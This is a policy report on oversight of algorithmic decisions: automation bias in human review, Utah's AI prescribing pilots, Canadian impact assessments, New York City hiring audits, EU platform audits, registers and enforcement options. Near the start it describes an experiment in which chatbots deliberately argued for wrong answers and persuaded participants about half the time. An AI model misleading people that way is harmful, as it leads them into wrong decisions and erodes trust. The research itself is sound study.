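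An officer who approves real targets has a harder job than these cadets, partly because her software is presumably right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds generally, reviewers will become less alert as AI improves.

### Checking advice from language models

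Language models generate arguments for their answers, which might help a reviewer find the flaw or might just persuade her. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer at first, and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one persuaded them no more often.

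Physicians answered more accurately with help from an AI that was usually right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions, then showed them the AI's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

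When the AI was wrong, physicians who had initially been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They resisted the AI's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is very wide. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises other research which found that sources can help people reject wrong answers. A source probably helps readers who notice that it contradicts the answer, but misleads those who see only that it is on the right subject.

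Human review worked well in a randomised trial with pathologists, who examine tissue for disease. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist adopting its wrong prediction did harm in only 12. The pathologists judged the tissue themselves, so they did not have to rely on the AI's answer alone to tell whether it was right.

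### How many errors get through

The number of wrong results that pass review equals the number of cases, times the system's error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer misses.

Suppose a benefits officer reviews 20 results an hour for 40 hours a week, 5% of the results are wrong, and she catches 65% of the errors. That is about the rate at which the physicians in Chanda's study resisted wrong advice. The rate is generous because it counts only cases in which the physician already had the right answer. Now suppose her agency doubles her workload, and her detection rate either stays the same or falls by half.

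| | Cases a week | Wrong results | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workload | 800 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Double workload, same attention | 1,600 | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| Double workload, half the detection rate | 1,600 | 80 | 26 | 54 |

In the last case, almost four times as many errors get through as before. But the officer still corrects 26 results a week, so a manager who counts only corrections would see no change. To notice the problem, the agency would have to recheck a sample of the results she approved.

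### Conditions for useful review

A reviewer with ten seconds cannot open a file, but more time doesn't reliably make people more critical. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes conflicting findings on time pressure and suggests that its effect depends on the task. Reviewers may need to be prompted to use the time. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to decide provisionally before seeing the software's suggestion. The physicians and the cadets both worked this way, which may have improved their results, but most clerks see the score first.

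The pathologists had the tissue and the child welfare staff had the caller's account, so both had information independent of the software. A clerk who sees only a score and the data that produced it can check the arithmetic but not whether the data are true. Explanations of the software's output are a poor substitute for independent information, because in several studies that Green reviews, they made people trust the software more even when it was wrong.

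**Authority to overrule.** A reviewer who may overrule the machine must also feel free to do so. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

**Feedback on errors.** Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence for this condition, which is often the hardest to meet. A recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A bank learns which borrowers default, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Such organisations could instead have a second person assess some rejected cases without seeing the machine's score.

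**No penalty for disagreeing.** None of these experiments tested penalties directly, but some agencies give reviewers an incentive to agree with the software. They require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may prevent careless overrides but also makes agreeing the quickest way to finish the day's work. An agency could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

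### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a design in which human review decreases in stages. In October 2026 it approved a pilot that lets an AI from a company called Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the three stages:

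1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, they check a weekly sample.

The agreement runs for 12 months from the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that it only relaxes certain rules and is not an endorsement. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, has a similar design. There, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's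 *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

It makes sense to review a system most closely when least is known about it, and acne creams are a fairly safe place to start. But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If the physicians found no mistakes among them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), assuming they would recognise every mistake. If they caught only 65% of mistakes, it could be as high as about 4.6%.

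The stages don't measure how many mistakes the physicians catch. The state could measure this by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, much as inspectors could test officers with false targets. The stages also don't show whether the AI prescribes better or worse than an ordinary doctor, which would require a comparison group. If the company updated the model after the 500th patient, the new version might get only the weekly check. Success with acne would be weak evidence for letting an AI start patients on riskier drugs.

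### When overrides make decisions worse

Some reviewers do more harm than good. In the hiring and lending experiment, most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which doctors who used AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated, while physicians who had seen its answers reached 82.6% across the whole study.

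In a normal week, the benefits officer corrects 26 errors, but she also sees 760 correct results. If she wrongly changes more than 26 of those, or about 3.4%, the agency would make fewer mistakes without her.

Gaudeul's generic models were more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85%, because they used gender and nationality. An employer who followed such a model might hire more productive people but still break discrimination law.

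A reviewer's override rate is a bad legal test of whether review is meaningful. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. A company could pass that test by overruling good results at random. It would be better to require evidence that the reviewer and the software together make fewer or less harmful mistakes than the software alone. Green wants agencies to publish such evidence and win public approval before they use an algorithm. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, proposes a similar requirement for the EU.

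If the evidence shows that human review adds nothing, the organisation should improve the software or stop using it. Keeping an ineffective reviewer mainly provides someone to blame, and the EU's data protection supervisor warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

None of this is a good argument against human review on request, because a person who contests a decision can supply facts that the software never had. An official who looked at the payslips of a student pursued by Robodebt would have seen that she owed nothing, without having to outguess an algorithm.

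## Do impact assessments, audits and public registers work?

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can hardly tell whether a system treats one group worse than others. Lawmakers have four tools for checking the system itself. In an impact assessment, an organisation studies the likely effects of its own system. In an audit, somebody outside the team that runs the system tests it against set criteria. A public register lists the systems in use, and incident reports record harm that systems have caused. All four produce documents, which help people only if an organisation then fixes or stops using a bad system.

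### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for federal departments, covers even software that follows fixed rules, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment that the directive requires is a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The answers become an impact level in three steps:

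1. Officials add up the risk points to get a raw score.
2. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, which takes 62 points, officials deduct 15% from the raw score.
3. They divide the result by 169. A system with up to 25% is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and above that at Level IV.

The level determines what the department must do. The main requirements below are from the directive as it stood before the government amended it in June 2025.

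| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts consulted | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

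Suppose a system has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system drops to Level II and can make the final decision without a person. Some of the safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision, reduce the risk. But departments also earn points for holding consultations and documenting their procedures, neither of which makes a model more accurate.

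Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never examined a risk may therefore face lighter duties than one that has found a problem.

### A model that closes benefit claims

Employment and Social Development Canada used the questionnaire for a model that sorts a backlog of employment insurance claims. New information about a claimant's earnings can change the benefit, so the department has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change and give the rest to officers.

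Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the model 30 points, or Level I, under an earlier version of the questionnaire. Questions about data produced 18 of those points, including four because the model uses personal information and four because it connects to other computer systems. The effect on people's finances added one point, because the department expected "little to no impact". The department also answered that its clients, many of whom have lost their jobs, were not particularly vulnerable.

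In the same form, the department acknowledged that the worst error would be closing the claim of someone entitled to more money. It reported that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If that means one in ten claims marked "no change" is wrong, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 mistakes. Officers check random samples and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But Level I does not require notice, so few claimants would know to ask.

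The scoring has also changed over time. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a similarly described tool scored 27 points and was rated Level II. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated updates to the criteria and scoring formula, which may explain the difference.

### Canada's record

Departments choose their own expert reviewers, who may work for the same government. For example, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, examined a model that assesses work permit applications, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. These reviewers work outside the department that built the model, but they don't work for anyone the model might harm.

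Publication seems patchy. When Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario and her colleagues published a list of about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government in 2024, departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Some of the tools predate the directive's cut-off of April 2020 and others don't affect decisions about individuals, so the gap doesn't show how many departments broke the rules. Outsiders cannot easily tell which tools are exempt.

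It is also hard to find a system that a department changed because of its assessment. One set of Canadian immigration tools can approve an applicant's eligibility for a work permit extension, but applications it does not approve go to an officer. This is a sensible safeguard, but Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* does not mention whether it came from the assessment the department completed.

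### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The United States has no similar duty for private companies. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would create one for large companies that use automated systems in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, credit, health care and education. These companies would have to test the systems before and during use, consult affected people where possible, and try to remove or reduce any serious harm they found. The duty would still apply if a person took part in the decision.

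Each year, companies would send a summary of each assessment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC would publish some of this information in a public register. Both the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law. The full assessments would stay with the companies, so the public would still depend on the FTC to notice a poor one.

Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats have introduced versions of the bill since 2019, most recently in 2025, but neither chamber has passed any of them. The 2025 version will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Its supporters could then reintroduce it in a Congress that their party controls.

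### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

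The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. An impact ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share selected from the group with the highest selection rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, so the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may discriminate.

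Applicants often leave out their sex or race, which can make the ratio unreliable. Suppose another 25 people applied without giving their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 125 women, and the ratio is 0.64. If it selected them all, women did slightly better than men. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they examined lacked sex or race data for some applicants. Under the most unfavourable assumptions about these applicants, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might be below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants.

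The ratio may also not reflect how an employer uses the scores. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but a recruiter with thousands of applications may read only the top 60. Nearly all of those 60 could be men even if men and women were equally likely to score above the median, which would give a perfect ratio of 1.

The law also leaves out age and disability, so an audit would not have tested Derek Mobley's claim that hiring software rejects older applicants. It does not require employers to act on a bad result, either. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance confirms this, although other discrimination laws still apply.

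### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits in late 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Most were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent the whole city. Still, 18 audits is very few given how common hiring software is.

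The main explanation is probably that the law's scope is narrow and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. One interviews whoever ranks highest, so the law requires an audit. The other gives the ranking and a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Because the ranking does not outweigh the opinion, this employer needs no audit, even though the software may be just as biased. Applicants and researchers cannot see the weights.

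If a company's website has no audit, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though that did not necessarily make its process fairer.

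Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win much more than that in a discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

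Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of these, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%. Some of the audits could not have revealed anything about real applicants. For example, at least one auditor tested a tool on scores from a random number generator.

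### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received few. Its commissioner testified in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations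 at the same companies.

The 32 companies were also poorly chosen. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took them from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the department could not have found an employer that had published nothing.

The department denied there was evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect stronger enforcement anyway. The planned changes should improve the audits that employers publish, but they will do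 little about employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms cannot exempt themselves from audits, because the European Commission designates the very large platforms that need them. Each designated platform must undergo an independent audit every year and publish the report, though it can remove confidential information. It must also respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, explaining what it will change or why it won't.

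The platform chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm. The DSA limits conflicts of interest. For example, it bars auditors that sold the platform related services in the previous year, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But an auditor that wants the contract again next year still has a reason not to be too strict.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Auditors generally found that platforms complied with most of the duties tested but failed some. A single failure is enough for a negative overall opinion, so that opinion doesn't distinguish a minor breach from a serious one. In some reports, auditors declined to reach conclusions about duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left some of the most important questions unanswered.

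Critics objected that auditors had often used the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks. An auditor can easily check whether a platform published a risk assessment on time, but judging whether the assessment was right is much harder because there is no agreed standard for, say, how many dieting videos in a row are too many for a teenager. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly observes that laws are often vague about what "auditing" an AI means.

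TikTok had been subject to yearly audits for more than two years when the Commission accused it of failing to assess the "rabbit hole effect". The Commission relied on its own investigation of the feed. Audits may make routine duties harder for platforms to neglect, but they have not replaced testing by the regulator.

### Registers of public systems

British government departments are supposed to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. The government made this mandatory for departments in February 2024, but through policy rather than statute, and with no fines. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37% of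 the 87 public bodies that replied had already deployed AI, often in more than one system. The register has grown since, but there is no complete count of government systems to compare it with.

The EU's database of high-risk systems will have a firmer legal basis, but most providers don't have to register anything until December 2027. Public authorities will also have to register the systems they use, while private companies will not. A job applicant could therefore use the database to look up a product that ranks CVs, but not to find out which private employers use it.

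American federal agencies publish yearly inventories, which cover far more systems than the British register. But in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. The gaps in the FBI's 2025 list suggest that the problem persists.

New York City's list of algorithmic tools has a similar weakness. After a state audit in September 2026, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the city relies on its agencies to declare their own tools. A city spokesman replied that this year's list was the longest yet, but its length doesn't show how many tools are missing.

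Registers can still be useful to people outside government. Journalists compared two versions of the Department of Homeland Security's inventory and noticed that the department had deleted risk information about its tools. A register gives journalists and lawyers something specific to ask about, though it cannot stop an agency from using a bad system.

### Reporting failures, as airlines do

In aviation, people report failures even when nobody is hurt. EU law requires pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report certain safety problems within 72 hours, and generally protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. Investigators can then find a faulty part or a confusing procedure before it causes a crash.

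In 2024 researchers at CSET, which runs the AGORA archive, proposed a similar system for AI. Organisations would have to report serious incidents and could voluntarily report less serious ones, and members of the public could also send in reports. The best-known collections of AI incidents depend heavily on news stories, so they miss failures that no journalist hears about.

Since 2021, the American road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could detect the omission because there was an injured person, a vehicle and a video.

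The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. These laws mainly concern severe harm from the model itself, so they would rarely cover a biased hiring tool. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will cover hiring and credit software only when the high-risk rules start to apply.

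Even then, incident reporting would work better for crashes than for unfair scores. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that anything went wrong, and her rejection may look normal to the employer. Regular testing across thousands of applicants is a better way to find unfair scores.

### What would make these tools work

*Null Compliance* recommends that the audit requirement cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Two employers using the same software would then both need an audit. Some harmless tools would need one too, but that seems acceptable, since employers can avoid the present law by describing their hiring process differently.

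The best evidence on independently paid auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered, and pollution is easier to measure than bias. But a city or regulator could copy the whole arrangement by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

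*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and which evidence to collect. The software usually belongs to a vendor, which may refuse to share it. Canada's directive requires a department that licenses a system to keep the right to test it and to let outside auditors test it. Other governments could easily put the same condition in their contracts.

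Auditors also need data on the people affected. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of software that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had used to choose which students to investigate for misusing grants. Official statistics on students' origins helped show that DUO had disproportionately checked students with a migration background. The minister apologised, and the government set aside money to repay thousands of students. DUO had cooperated with the auditors only after journalists exposed the pattern.

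An employer in New York can publish a very low impact ratio and keep using the tool. Adding a penalty for low ratios could make matters worse, because even more employers would decide that the law did not apply to them. Lawmakers therefore have to fix the law's scope first.

The penalty shouldn't be automatic either, because one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. A low ratio should instead require the employer to investigate and, if it cannot justify the difference, to change the tool or stop using it.

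## Who should enforce the rules, and who should pay for a wrong decision?

An audit or a register helps people only if somebody makes the organisation fix its system. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about who that should be. Some want to strengthen the regulators that already supervise each sector. Others want one general AI law, a new agency that approves systems before use, or hardly any new duties. Two examples help to compare these proposals: a video app that keeps showing dieting videos to a teenager, and a health insurer that stops paying for nursing care on the day its software predicts the patient will no longer need it.

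### Stronger sector regulators

A regulator that knows its field can tell when a test is meaningless. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) gives the example of medical software that labels every patient healthy. If 1% of patients are ill, the software is 99% accurate but dangerous, because it misses every ill patient. The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", while EU law on medical devices requires a clinical evaluation and a favourable balance of benefits and risks.

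The study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it with support from the German AI Association, an industry group. The researchers conclude that banks and insurers face overlapping duties. Article 17(4) of the AI Act lets a bank use its existing controls to meet most of its quality management duty, but the Act gives no similar guidance for the duties on data, records and human oversight. Hacker and colleagues would take credit scoring and insurance off the Act's high-risk list, add what is missing from financial law, such as human oversight, and create a separate directive for AI at work.

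EU lawmakers took a similar route for machinery in July 2026, but left credit, insurance and employment on the list. One civil society lawyer told the researchers that "simplification" is often a cover for weakening protection. Protection could weaken if lawmakers deleted the old duties before agreeing on new ones. For products such as medical devices, Hacker and colleagues propose that any sector that has not updated its own rules by August 2028 should automatically come back under the AI Act. Insurance and credit would need the same safeguard.

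In the United States, state insurance departments could examine the insurer's software. Under guidance they have adopted, about half the states expect insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI and to show it to examiners. But federal agencies oversee Medicare Advantage and the health plans that large employers fund themselves. The Labor Department oversees those employer plans and has more than 10,000 benefit plans for each investigator, so it would probably not notice a bad model unless many patients complained.

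The European Commission acts as the feed's sector regulator under the Digital Services Act. It has strong powers but works slowly. It opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024, issued a preliminary finding on addictive design two years later, and issued another on the "rabbit hole effect" only in November 2026. A user who was 13 when the investigation opened was 15 or 16 by the second finding. The United States has no such regulator, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices.

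### One general AI law

A general law can cover hiring and housing, which often have no strong regulator. It also gives companies one set of requirements when they sell similar software to employers, universities and banks. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority. Wachter wants the Act to require independent bodies to assess high-risk systems, and to add the uses she finds missing, such as recommender systems, to the high-risk list.

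Even a general law like the AI Act relies on sector regulators. It normally makes financial supervisors responsible for the high-risk systems of banks and insurers. Other authorities may oversee other systems, and a civil society representative told Hacker and colleagues that disputes between authorities over who is responsible could leave ordinary people unsure whom to ask.

A general law also needs staff to enforce it. Colorado budgeted for less than half of one full-time position in the first year of its new law. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it mainly supervises general-purpose models, not the software of individual employers or insurers.

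The AI Act would currently do little in either example, because its high-risk list does not include feeds or expressly mention refusals to pay for care. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques might cover an extreme feed, but an authority would have to show that the technique seriously distorted people's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Adding these refusals to the list would be easy, and would require the developer of the insurer's software to test it before sale. Adding feeds would achieve less, because there is no correct order of posts to test them against.

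### An agency that approves systems before use

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The developer of a complex and dangerous algorithm would have to show that it was safe and effective for its intended use, and that there were adequate safeguards against misuse. Most software would need no approval.

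The agency could set numerical standards. In Tutt's examples, a self-driving system would need a fatal accident rate below 1.13 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence, and hiring software would not be allowed to underrepresent a protected group by more than 20%. The agency could also approve a driving system for motorways only and punish a company that marketed it for other roads.

Tutt prefers a central agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two regulators could treat it differently and fail to share what they learned. He also draws on Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for a single consumer finance regulator. They argued that banking regulators had little motivation to use their power to protect borrowers, while the Federal Trade Commission was motivated but didn't have enough power.

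The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took up the idea of FDA-style approval for AI in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Companies that need approval have to produce evidence about their products and have a strong reason to obey the agency, whereas rich technology firms can simply budget for fines. But in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, the institute warns of box-ticking, neglect of agencies' existing powers, and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over their regulator.

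The main objection is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back one advanced model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies can withstand the wait while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. The FDA's own experience with AI is less alarming, as it has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most took a route in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route is quicker, but it often provides little direct evidence that the device helps patients.

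In May 2026 the Trump administration considered a formal approval process for new AI models. Lyons (2026) objected in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would harm competition and add little security. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the president postponed the signing on the day of the ceremony. The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), only invites developers to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. It deals with the models' hacking ability, so it would not lead anyone to examine an insurer's software.

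Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers even this scheme a disguised licensing system. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he points out that after Anthropic widened access to its latest models, the White House imposed export controls on the company without a public standard for what made the models dangerous. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, but thinks a process set by Congress, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would be harder to abuse. An agency that approved insurers' software would need those protections too.

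The insurer's software is a good candidate for approval, because the agency could test its predictions on past patients whose recovery times are known. The agency could then approve the software for planning care but not for ending payment. It would still have to inspect insurers afterwards, since an employee can use the same prediction for either purpose.

Approval would work badly for the feed. Tutt himself writes that algorithms that predict which films people want to watch "are not necessarily dangerous if they fail". A feed may do the most harm when it succeeds in holding a teenager's attention. The agency would have to decide what counts as a safe and effective feed, and keep re-examining the feed as the company retrained the model. American platforms would also argue that needing permission to rank posts violates the First Amendment.

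### Existing law with few new duties

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards instead of creating a new federal body to regulate AI. A "minimally burdensome" national standard would replace state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but states could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports the plan in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, arguing that innovators and the public need clear rules.

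The White House would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that is legal without it. Supporters can fairly argue that discrimination and fraud are already illegal, with or without AI. Extra duties may also discourage a bank from replacing a biased clerk with a fairer model. But the principle could affect many laws. For example, New York's required notice about algorithmic prices might not survive, because a shop may usually charge customers different prices without using AI. The plan is only a recommendation for now, and in August The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported that no federal framework had got out of committee.

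Under this approach, the teenager's family would have to sue, as the plaintiff in the Los Angeles case did. The patient could appeal or sue for breach of contract, and Medicare could act if it had paid for the insurance. Existing law may work well for someone who knows about a mistake and can afford to contest it, but it is much less likely to reveal that a model cuts off thousands of patients too early.

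Even strict laws rarely lead to penalties when regulators depend on complaints. The privacy group noyb calculated from official statistics that 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of the other cases may not have deserved one, but a company that breaks the rules can reasonably expect to avoid a fine.

Combining these approaches would make sense. A medical or insurance regulator could approve coverage software before use, a platform regulator could keep testing feeds, and a general law could cover fields such as hiring that have no specialist regulator.

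### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. But the court that had to enforce the judgment was unsure what the company had to tell her, so it asked the Court of Justice.

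The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say it would have accepted her with one late payment on record instead of three. She could then check whether she had paid late three times.

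Companies often refuse to explain a score, arguing that their method is a trade secret. Under this ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access where a trade secret is at stake.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerns automated decisions under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using AI. It applies to most systems on the high-risk list, but not to those for critical infrastructure. Someone affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety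 or fundamental rights.

A job applicant could use this right even if a recruiter had read her application, but she will probably have to wait until December 2027, when the rules for listed systems start. The teenager could not use it because the list doesn't include feeds. The patient might not be able to use it either.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may also be open to legal challenge when workers use it. The EU based most of the Act on its power to harmonise the internal market, which does not extend to rules on the rights of employees, and Hacker and colleagues argue that Article 86 may exceed that power where it protects workers. A separate directive on AI at work, based on the EU's powers over social policy, would remove the doubt.

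### Proving that software caused the harm

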